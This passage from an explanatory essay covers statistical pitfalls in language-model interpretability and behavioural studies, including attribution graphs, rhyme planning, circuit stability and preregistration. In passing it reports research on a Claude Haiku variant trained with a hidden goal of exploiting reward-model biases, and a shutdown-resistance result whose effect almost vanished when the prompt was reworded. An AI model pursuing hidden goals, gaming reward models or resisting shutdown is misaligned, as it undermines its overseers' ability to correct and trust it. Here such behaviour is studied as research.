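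A graph also shows only active features by default, although a behaviour sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features could have been active. Anthropic's researchers discovered this by comparing his name with an invented one, Michael Batkin.

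A sample of readable graphs will therefore contain too many computations that run through active, recognisable features. This could make an estimate of how often a model reasons in several steps too high or too low. It may be too high because a short chain of clear concepts makes a graph easier to read, or too low because longer chains may be too tangled to follow.

Lindsey and colleagues also say that, even in their successful cases, the discoveries they highlight cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their diagrams are simplifications that involve subjective choices. Two features with different labels may belong to one mechanism, so the overlap the researchers find between prompts is a lower bound on the machinery those prompts share. Some of their checks are also weaker than they look. When the researchers change a feature, they hold earlier layers at the altered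 values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, where agreement isn't guaranteed.

Failing to find a mechanism is especially weak evidence. Suppose an auditor gives a model a 20% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and the method would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

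0.20 × 0.75 / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16

The auditor's estimate has fallen from 20% to 16%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise expect a clean result from their current methods to justify only "a very modest update" in a safety argument.

Once a researcher has picked out a feature, checking it on more prompts takes much less work than reading more graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a version of Haiku that was trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A feature representing the idea of these biases was active on all 100 short prompts in a chat format, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. The lower limit on how often the feature is active on chat prompts of this kind is therefore about 96%.

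A feature may be active on a prompt but contribute little to the answer. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, this model answered "Chocolate", one of the biased responses it had learned. In the graph, most of the push towards that answer came from paths that didn't depend on the bias features, although suppressing those features was enough to change the answer to "Vegetables". Counting the prompts on which a feature is active shows how common a representation is, but researchers must also intervene on each prompt to measure how often the model uses it.

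### The case for small samples

A single well-tested case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Haiku improvised its rhymes, choosing the last word of a line only when it got there, but in the rabbit couplet described earlier they found evidence that it planned the rhyme in advance. If the interventions on that couplet are sound, the claim that language models never plan a rhyme is false, however many other couplets they improvise.

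This argument requires a universal claim and a case that holds up under hostile scrutiny. A graph with hundreds of nodes can be interpreted in many ways, and a researcher who looks long enough may find an appealing interpretation by chance. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of any intervention. They report finding mechanisms in the graphs that they would not have guessed, but say this judgement is subjective and not based on preregistered hypotheses or a blinded comparison.

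Small samples can also be adequate when an effect is very large. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku had a 99.7% probability of starting its reply by declining to answer. When the researchers amplified a group of features that normally indicate a known answer, that probability fell to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely reply at 51%. The researchers can read these probabilities directly from the software, so there is no sampling error for this prompt, and the change is clear without a significance test.

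A large effect identifies a mechanism only if the intervention resembles something the model does on its own. The same experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* needed feature strengths well above those on the original prompts, which the researchers take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Turning up the "unknown name" features should also have made Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, but its output broke down instead. A convincing small study would report such failures, try several strengths, and show that turning up random features by the same amount doesn't have the same effect.

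Psychologists have had a similar argument about sample size. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends experiments that take many measurements from a few people. It appeared after a large project had repeated 100 published psychology studies and failed to reproduce about two-thirds of them, and after some leading journals had begun automatically rejecting studies with small samples. Smith and Little argue that larger samples won't fix imprecise measurement or weak theory. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting in the nineteenth century by testing only himself, and the result has held up since. Smith and Little concede that a few famous studies that held up are weak evidence about the average small study.

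Their defence depends on how these experiments are run. In vision research, for example, experimenters measure quantities such as contrast and exposure time on well-understood scales. They compare the results with theories that predict the shape of a whole curve, which is a harder test than predicting that one condition will score higher than another. They also run many trials with each person to reduce the variation within that person's results. Where people differ little from one another, two or three people are then enough, and each additional person serves as a replication of the whole experiment.

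Ebbinghaus's experiments are less of a precedent for small interpretability studies than they first appear, because he had one participant but a vast number of trials. If the model is the participant, the equivalent design is a behavioural experiment with thousands of prompts, and ten attribution graphs amount to ten trials. Each graph contains hundreds of precise measurements, and repeating an intervention gives the same probabilities every time, but all the measurements in a graph describe the model's response to a single prompt.

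Ten prompts can represent the rest only if the model processes prompts of the same type in much the same way, as observers in a vision experiment tend to respond alike. That is doubtful, since Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) report that circuits differ between prompts even within one fixed task. The theories are also weaker than those in vision research, because most graphs predict only the direction of an effect, such as that suppressing one group of features will weaken another. Haiku's addition graph did predict exact digits, but one of the two predictions described earlier was off by one.

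*When small data beats big data* (2018) offers a more general defence, arguing that a good small sample can support better conclusions than a poor large one. This is because an estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from ten random prompts has a typical error of about 16 percentage points. An estimate from 3,000 prompts whose source has a rate of 70% will be off by about 20 points, and adding more prompts from that source won't fix this, so the ten random prompts are the better sample. Ten readable graphs out of 40 don't have this advantage, because they are both few and selected.

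### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Both methods have been used to study whether language models combine facts internally. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". This correct answer doesn't show whether Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

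The attribution graph Lindsey and colleagues drew for this prompt contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model output words that weren't capitals.

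In a further test, the researchers replaced the middle step. They built a second graph from a prompt about Oakland and took its "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with some places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into a computation about states.

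These tests are good evidence that an internal representation of the state influences the answer on these prompts. The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. Few behavioural experiments could have found this, because both routes lead to the same correct word. But one graph doesn't show how often the two-step route appears in other questions, or how often it is strong enough to produce the right answer by itself.

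Researchers measure success on such questions with large sets of two-hop questions, which require the model to combine two facts. A fair test has to exclude questions for which the model lacks one of the facts. In 2023 Press and colleagues therefore defined a compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong even though it can answer both parts separately:

gap = wrong two-hop answers / two-hop questions whose parts the model answers correctly

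If a model knows both facts needed for each of 1,200 questions but answers only 720 correctly, the gap is 40%, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the questions are independent. If the questions are divided equally among eight types of fact, each type has 150 questions and a margin of about 8 points. That is precise enough to show whether the model handles some types much better than others, which ten graphs could not do.

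*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research, including work by Yang and colleagues from 2024, and reports that failures vary with the subject area and the setting. A high score on questions about cities and states would therefore be a poor guide to performance on questions about other kinds of fact.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a newer experiment, in which researchers trained models from scratch under controlled conditions and tested them on a two-hop question in seven short sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks for a birth year that the model can find only by following one of those links. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. No model reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The 8-billion-parameter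 transformers, which use the standard architecture for language models, scored about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

These facts were in the prompt, whereas Haiku had to recall its facts about Dallas from training, so the two results don't conflict. Commercial models are also trained on much more than a trillion tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how they would perform. It does show how late this ability appears under one controlled training procedure, and the result held with other wordings and answer formats.

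The 50% score also doesn't show how the better models reached their answers. A model that solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would score 0.25 + 0.75/3, or 50%. A model that never followed a link, but could always rule out one of the three answers and guessed between the other two, would also score 50%. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need either questions on which the two models would score differently or to check whether the model represents the linked person before it answers.

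Question sets had established how often models fail in this way, and internal analyses have helped explain the failures by locating a point where the computation goes wrong. According to the review in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, models often retrieve the middle fact correctly but fail to use it in their later layers. Lindsey and colleagues cite work suggesting that this is because the second step can come too late, in layers that lack the machinery for it, even though earlier layers have the necessary knowledge.

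The automated labelling described earlier combines the two designs. It found features for the middle step in 97 of 100 graphs for Gemma-2-2B. If those questions were a random sample of their type, the 95% interval for how often such features appear would be about 91% to 99%. The interval would only estimate how often the middle step is present, and a direct shortcut could still contribute to any of the 97 answers.

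### Rhymes planned in advance

How often Haiku plans ahead when writing rhyming couplets is harder to measure, because the researchers have no list of correct intermediate steps to look for. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. They say that in the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned one.

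The two explanations imply different rates of planning. If we ignore false alarms, the share of poems in which researchers find a plan equals the share in which the model plans, multiplied by the chance that the method detects an existing plan. If detection is perfect, Haiku plans in half of these poems. If the transcoder has usable features for 70% of planned words, Haiku plans in about 71% of them, and if it has features for only half, Haiku may plan every time. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a separate estimate of the detection rate.

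The researchers also took a random sample of 25 poems and injected features for "rabbit" and "green" at the point where the model would normally form a plan. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem received both words, there were 50 injections. The margin of error is then about 13 percentage points if the injections are independent, but it could be as large as 18 if the two injections in a poem tend to succeed or fail together.

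One of the published successes ends in "hare" although the researchers injected "rabbit", so it is unclear how strictly the scoring required the exact word. More importantly, the 70% measures how often a plan the researchers impose controls the ending, not how often the model forms its own plan.

The rabbit couplet supports a more detailed claim. The researchers used attribution graphs to locate the planned words on the newline token, the line break before the second line, and their intervention affected the final word only when they applied it there. The plan also influenced earlier words in the line. "Rabbit" features promoted the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and suppressing them changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit".

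Later studies separate these two parts of the finding. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses "forward planning" for a representation of the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and "backward planning" for choosing intermediate words that lead up to it. It reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open-weights models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. That is a much better sample of models than one version of Claude, although models from the same family are unlikely to be independent.

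The agreement is weaker on where and when planning appears. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict the rhyme word from different positions in the couplet. If the model prepares a rhyme at the newline, a probe there should do better than one on the words that follow. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the newline probe's advantage was clearly above zero only in the largest model. A probe can read information that the model never uses, so this result is evidence that the model represents the rhyme, but an intervention is needed to establish what role that representation plays.

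*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports such an intervention on the Qwen3 family. The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and steered the model towards another rhyme. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning. The researchers then tested whether the intermediate words had helped the models reach it. With the steering still on, the models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme after the original intermediate words as after words they had written under steering. The study therefore found no backward planning in these couplets, whereas Haiku's choice of "like" is evidence of it in at least one couplet.

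The result is different again in the smallest models. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the suppress-and-inject test on four open-weights models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The main tests covered 444 combinations of a prompt and a replacement rhyme, and 247 of them showed a detectable effect. In all 247, the intervention worked best on the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, and had no useful effect at the newline.

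Those 247 combinations came from only four prompts per transcoder, so they can't be treated as independent. If they were independent, the lower limit on the prevalence of this pattern would be above 98%. For the two models with effects large enough to change the text, Jacopin also reports the result by prompt, as four out of four for each model, with an interval from 40% to 100%. As with filled-in templates, the number of prompts limits the conclusion more than the number of combinations does.

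Jacopin also used random features as a control. Most of them also had their greatest effect at the last token, where an injected feature most directly influences the next word, so the position alone is not evidence about rhyming. In the two models with substantial effects, the rhyme features were between about a hundred and a hundred thousand times as effective as the best random ones, and this difference is the evidence that they have something to do with the rhyme.

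A plan has little chance to affect the text when the prompt stops just before the rhyme, so Jacopin also had the models write whole lines. When a word was injected at the newline, the models usually began the line with it and kept the same rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a near-identical poem with a different rhyme. This test doesn't rely on a transcoder, so features missing from the transcoder can't explain a failure. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline, and the test could detect an effect of 1.4%.

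This is stronger evidence of absence than an attribution graph with no visible plan, because the sample is large and the method doesn't depend on recognising the right feature. But it covers only small models and a narrow set of poems. Jacopin describes it as a boundary condition on the original finding rather than a refutation. That is reasonable, because even if models this small improvise every rhyme, Haiku could still plan some of its own.

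## Do the findings survive a change of prompts or of analyst's settings?

Each of these studies involves dozens of small decisions. A behavioural researcher chooses a wording, a temperature and a rule for scoring refusals. A researcher looking for a circuit chooses how to disable a component and how strong a connection must be to count. One complete set of these choices is a specification, and many published results come from only one. Researchers can test such a result by repeating the study with other choices that a competent colleague might have made and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis, and researchers have now run large ones on both kinds of evidence about language models.

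### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Anchoring is a well-documented bias in human judgement, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, looked for the same bias in nine models from three families. She also varied the system prompt (a humanlike persona, an incentive or nothing), the distance of the anchor, the way the prompt presented it, the question and the treatment of outliers. The number of specifications was

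9 models × 3 system prompts × 3 distances × 3 presentations × 5 questions × 2 outlier rules = 2,430

For each specification, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it attracts the estimate. Human studies typically give values between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' values ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick specifications that show humanlike anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. They could even pick three models from different families that happen to agree and present them as a robustness check.

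Part of this spread may be real. Models can differ from one another, and a distant anchor may have a different effect from a near one, so finding the bias in one model family but not another would itself be a result. The outlier rule is closer to an arbitrary choice. The overall range doesn't show how much of the spread comes from each kind of choice. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models are subject to anchoring, but the exercise is still good evidence that one specification can't support a general claim about them.

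### Why cheap experiments are easy to search

Suppose a feature of the prompt has no effect at all. A test at the 5% level will still find one in 5% of cases, and the chance that at least one of *k* independent tests does so is

1 − 0.95^*k*

which passes 50% at 14 tests and reaches 90% at 45. Tests on overlapping data are not independent, so the chance rises more slowly in practice. At the half a cent per answer that Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost, 14 tests with 30 answers to each of two prompts would cost about four dollars. A psychologist would have to recruit 14 groups of participants.

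Vaccaro argues that this combination of easy repetition and wide choice is unusual. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but the expense discourages them from trying everything. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but the test questions and the scoring are fixed. In a behavioural experiment on a language model, another attempt takes seconds, and the abandoned attempts don't appear in the published paper. A researcher can mislead readers without intending to, because rewording a prompt until it "works" feels like ordinary debugging. Publishing the code lets others reproduce the final numbers, but it doesn't show them the earlier attempts.

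In 2023 Horton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the low cost, writing that when an experiment takes a dollar and 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing too, yet registries for such reviews have wide support because reviewers have so many choices to make. Horton and colleagues are partly right, because low costs also help critics. The reader who reworded Palisade's shutdown prompt showed, without a laboratory, that the resistance almost vanished. But this kind of correction depends on somebody choosing to run the test, and only the original researchers know how many versions they tried.

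### What a preregistration contains

Vaccaro's template for experiments on language models covers the choices a researcher could otherwise adjust after seeing the results. Researchers first record the exact model version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4", and the temperature, random seeds, token limits and number of retries. If the model runs on a company's servers, they add the date of access, because the company may change the model without renaming it. They also copy out every prompt in full, including the system message and any worked examples.

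A less familiar requirement is to report the pilot history, meaning how many versions of the prompt the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is often legitimate, but readers need to know about it, since the researchers may have kept the fifteenth because it produced the expected answer.

The template then separates confirmatory tests, which check a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for new hypotheses. For each confirmatory test, researchers name the main outcome, the statistical method and the result that would count as support. If another model scores the answers, they also specify its version and instructions. In Young's test of planted hints, described earlier, that choice alone changed the overall rate by 13 points. Exclusion rules cover refusals and malformed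 answers. A researcher might count a refusal as a "no", ask again or drop it. Each option is defensible if the researcher chooses it before knowing which gives the better result.

For robustness checks, researchers also list every model and wording they plan to try, then report all the results, since agreement among three planned models is much stronger evidence than agreement among the best three of six. The template lets them change the study according to a rule written beforehand, such as adding 500 tokens of context to the prompts if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%. They also declare that they have not begun collecting data.

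### When the model already exists

That declaration is hard to verify because a released language model can be queried at any time. A researcher can search for a specification that works, register it and then run it again. In a clinical trial, by contrast, nobody can look at the results of patients who haven't enrolled yet. The pilot history is meant to expose such searches, but it relies on researchers to report it honestly.

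Researchers also use "pre-registered" loosely. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, it means that the researchers saved a numerical prediction in a timestamped file before collecting the data. They say that these files are local records, not entries in an independent registry. Such a file is useful, but it gives outsiders less assurance than a registry entry would about when it was written and whether there were others.

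Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the whole analysis, together with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released. Nobody can have tuned the prompt on that model, because it didn't exist when the analysis was registered. During the period studied, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

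Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks in which any finding would be false. In one, a model judged whether peer reviews written in 2020, before AI tools were widely available, were AI-generated. In the other, it judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, using diaries in which neither day was lower on average. They counted a false finding when the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. In the first task, there were 23 cases of a configuration producing a false finding on one model, and in 17 of them it did not produce one on the next model. In the second task, this happened in 32 of 44 cases. The researchers registered the procedure in March 2026, after 14 of the models had come out and before the other six did. Seven configurations produced false findings on the last model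 before registration, but only one did so on the first model after it, Grok 4.20.

In the calorie task, 44 of the 184 valid results overall, or 24%, crossed the 53% line. A configuration that crossed it on one model also crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so success on one model gave it almost no advantage. That supports the protocol, but it also suggests that many of the false findings were chance results just over a low threshold. Flipping a coin 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. Testing on new diaries might have exposed these results just as well as testing on a new model did.

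The protocol suits researchers who use a model as a measuring instrument. If the question is why Gemma misreads a particular function, failing to find the error in the next model wouldn't refute anything about Gemma. Researchers could instead register the analysis and then collect new prompts, preferably from people who don't know the hypothesis.

### Registered predictions and their outcomes

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports the failure of a preregistered prediction. People who write an essay in favour of a position they reject often move towards that position, especially if they believe they chose to write the essay. Lehr and colleagues tested GPT-4o for the same effect. In the first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated topic, each in a separate conversation. It then rated Putin on four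 scales, with an instruction to ignore the essay. Its ratings moved about one standard deviation towards whichever position on Putin it had argued.

The second study had 900 conversations. In half of them, the prompt told the model it was free to choose which essay to write, and in the other half the prompt assigned one. The researchers predicted that the choice would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of self. The gap between the ratings after favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 standard deviations without a choice and 2.32 with one. The effect of choice was statistically significant for both kinds of essay and remained when the researchers adjusted for essay quality, as rated by another model. They concluded that GPT-4o has an analogue of humanlike selfhood.

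Lehr and colleagues had predicted the opposite, so it is hard to accuse them of searching for the effect. But all 900 conversations were about one politician, and the free-choice instruction, unlike the other one, also explained that one kind of essay would be more useful to the researchers. Cummins and colleagues object in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers. Lehr and colleagues respond in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they claimed only that the model mimics the human pattern, and they offer new data against the objection. The original preregistration can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept that the ratings moved and disagree about why.

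In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) registered rival predictions for a study that combined behavioural and internal evidence. They had Gemma 4 12B rate the motives of a doctor who discovers that a colleague is committing billing fraud. Models tend to credit a whistleblower with more duty and concern for others, and less self-interest and malice, than people do. Either the model represents the motives that way internally, or it changes them when it reports them. Wu and Shi trained probes on texts that state a motive outright, and put the probe readings and the ratings on a common scale, with 1 for texts that state the motive and 0 for texts that state its opposite.

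The researchers fixed the decision rule, the layers and the exclusions, then ran 200 new simulated respondents in each condition. In the conditions they had registered for the test, the ratings of duty and concern exceeded the internal readings by 0.49 to 0.74. They found no significant difference for self-interest or malice, but this does not rule out some suppression of self-interest, for which one of the intervals ran from −0.21 to 0.13.

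The confirmatory run matched the pilot to within 0.02 throughout. It used new personas with the same scenario. The agreement therefore suggests that the pilot result was not a fluke of its particular personas, but it does not show whether the pattern extends to other kinds of wrongdoing.

### Circuits from resampled data

Repeating a circuit search with slightly different data or settings is the equivalent of rewording a prompt. In an early formal check, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether a given circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model came close to the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Even if a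 circuit passes all three tests, other circuits might pass them too.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the circuit itself changes. Automated searches use the activation patching described earlier to score each connection, or edge, on every prompt. They then keep the edges with the highest average scores. A different set of prompts shifts the averages, so edges near the cut-off enter or leave the circuit.

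When Méloux and colleagues calculated the scores exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts for one task was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based estimate that many researchers use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see what this does to circuits, they repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three simple language tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

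*J* = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

When the prompts were resampled with replacement, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The average rose to 0.79 with fresh datasets of the same kind and to 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, although one of the tasks had no paraphrases. Resampling old prompts probably changed the circuits more than using new ones did because it leaves out over a third of the prompts and repeats others, so each resampled set contains less information. If so, larger datasets would remove part of the instability.

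Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Their own average is well below 0.8.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. They tried seven combinations on an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B and compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. On the date-completion task from the Goodfire replication, known as "greater than", five combinations produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on roughly 20% of prompts, about as often as the central circuit did. But their overlap with the central circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. At the lowest overlap, the two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. A researcher who judged circuits only by how well they reproduce the model would have no reason to prefer one of these to another.

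Another standard task is indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Two of the seven circuits for this task had just one edge in common out of 14, but all seven disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none was a good account of it to begin with. On the third task, matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, the circuits were fairly stable, with every overlap above 0.5, but they disagreed with the model about three-quarters of the time.

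### Different circuits, the same computation

Two different circuits may also be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt contains a run of random words, some filler and the same run again, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. The researchers varied only how common the words were. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three datasets for each, and so obtained 15 circuits in each of five models from Pythia, a family of open research models. The five models have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

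The circuits for rare and common words contained different edges, and those for rare words were larger. Functional tests gave no reliable evidence that the models have special machinery for rare words, although the circuit diagrams alone would probably suggest it. Edges that appeared in the circuit for only one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the computation. They call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". They explain it by proposing that a model has several redundant routes to the same answer, and that small differences in the data determine which routes the search removes.

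To check whether their finding of no difference could be due to an insensitive test, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained six small models on a task with two rules known to depend on different components. The same procedure detected the difference in both structure and function. On the copying task, it had 80% power to detect an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller advantages. The study also didn't examine specialisation within a component or at particular word positions.

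### 15,840 specifications on GPT-2 Small

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a much larger test of analysts' settings. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would file compatible statements. The test used GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John.

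The preregistered plan combined seven ways of scoring edges with seven ways of disabling them. Five of the latter could each use four kinds of altered prompt. With two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts, that made

7 × (5 × 4 + 2) × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches

Four measures of circuit quality and three cut-offs brought the total to 18,480 specifications. One of the scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cut-off, and the other 7,561 produced a statement.

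A fixed program translated each circuit into one of nine statements about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. If *n*c specifications out of *N* give statement *c*, the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements is

*F* = 1 − [sum over *c* of *n*c(*n*c − 1)] / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

The result was 73.2%, out of a possible maximum of about 89% with nine statements. The most common statement, a large circuit mainly in early layers, came from 41% of specifications, and the next most common, a small circuit mainly in late layers, came from 28%. Mahale proposes that a regulator should accept a statement only if a large majority of defensible specifications agree on it, and even the loosest standard in the plan was 80%.

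No single choice caused most of the disagreement. Holding the quality measure constant reduced it most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Holding the random sample of prompts constant made almost no difference, which suggests that statements this coarse can stay the same under resampling that changes individual edges.

The circuits themselves overlapped very little. The median pair shared 4% of their edges, largely because the circuits differed so much in size. A third had 10 edges and over a quarter had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of only 0.1%. Based on the published counts, about 47% of all pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, so they cannot share more than 4% of their edges. The two most common statements may likewise be less contradictory than Mahale suggests, since the small late-layer circuit could be the last stage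 of the large one.

Mahale deals with the problem by comparing only circuits of equal size and removing size from the statement, so that only the location is left. Of these pairs, 27.1% still disagreed, with an interval from 25.5% to 28.6%. The preregistered threshold was 20%. Random sets of edges of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits do contain some information about location. Both averages conceal large differences between sizes, as the figures for the nine-statement version show:

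| Edges | Circuits | Discovered circuits: pairs that disagree | Random edges: pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The perfect agreement among the largest circuits is not evidence of stability, because random sets of that size also always give the same statement. At every smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, so 27.1% probably underestimates the disagreement for circuits small enough to be worth reading.

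All of this comes from one author's study of one task in a small model released in 2019. The 52% of specifications that were discarded were also spread very unevenly across the quality measures. One measure lost 0.3% of its specifications and another lost 78%, so the first supplied just over half of the circuits instead of a quarter. The calculation weights every specification equally, although experienced researchers may regard some as much better than others, and the intervals describe uncertainty only within this grid. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

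### Are the circuits interchangeable?

If Mahale's circuits all performed the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for theirs, the disagreement would be mostly about description. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

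κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The two studies can both be right because they varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts but kept one search method, with one cut-off per model. Mahale changed the method's settings. The studies also differ in their evidence about function. Bayat Makou and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy, which can be the same for two circuits that make mistakes on different prompts. If each circuit is right on 95% of prompts and their mistakes don't overlap, they agree about 90% of the time but have a kappa near zero.

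Mahale's largest circuits resemble that pair, with an accuracy of 95% and raw agreement of 92%. The smallest have an accuracy of 51%, about what guessing between two names would give, and circuits that guess would agree only by chance. So the low kappa covers both good circuits that make unrelated mistakes and circuits that can't do the task. The quality of the search may also matter. On the copying task, one form of edge attribution recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while Bayat Makou and colleagues' method recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size. Mahale's searches all used edge-attribution methods. A more direct comparison would apply both tests to circuits that perform the task well.

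Neither study examined attribution graphs, which trace features instead of connections between whole components. Building these graphs also involves choices, such as which transcoder to use, how heavily to prune and how to group the features. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider it an open question whether circuits built from features vary in the same way.

The variation in circuits also means something different from the variation in the anchoring experiment. Rewording a prompt changes the model's input, so two wordings can give different results that are both true of the model. A different cut-off or quality measure does not change the model's computation, so any change in the conclusion about that computation comes from the analysis. Some settings, such as the choice of altered prompt, also change the question under study.

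### What preregistration can and can't fix

Preregistration removes one source of error, the choices researchers make after seeing the results. Mahale recorded the plan, along with abstracts drafted for either outcome, in a dated entry in a public code repository, and so couldn't adjust the nine statements afterwards to produce more disagreement. Preregistration would also help with attribution graphs. If researchers registered their list of prompts before drawing any graphs, readers could see how many prompts yielded nothing readable.

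A registered measure can still be a poor one. Mahale had planned to test whether the statements differ more than the circuits' behaviour does, and the difference was 33 points, far above the registered threshold of 10. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the difference fell short of the threshold at six of the ten sizes and was negative at five of those six. Pooling all the sizes also made the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones, although they were more stable overall when compared at equal sizes. The paper reports both versions, but the registered figures alone give a less accurate picture.

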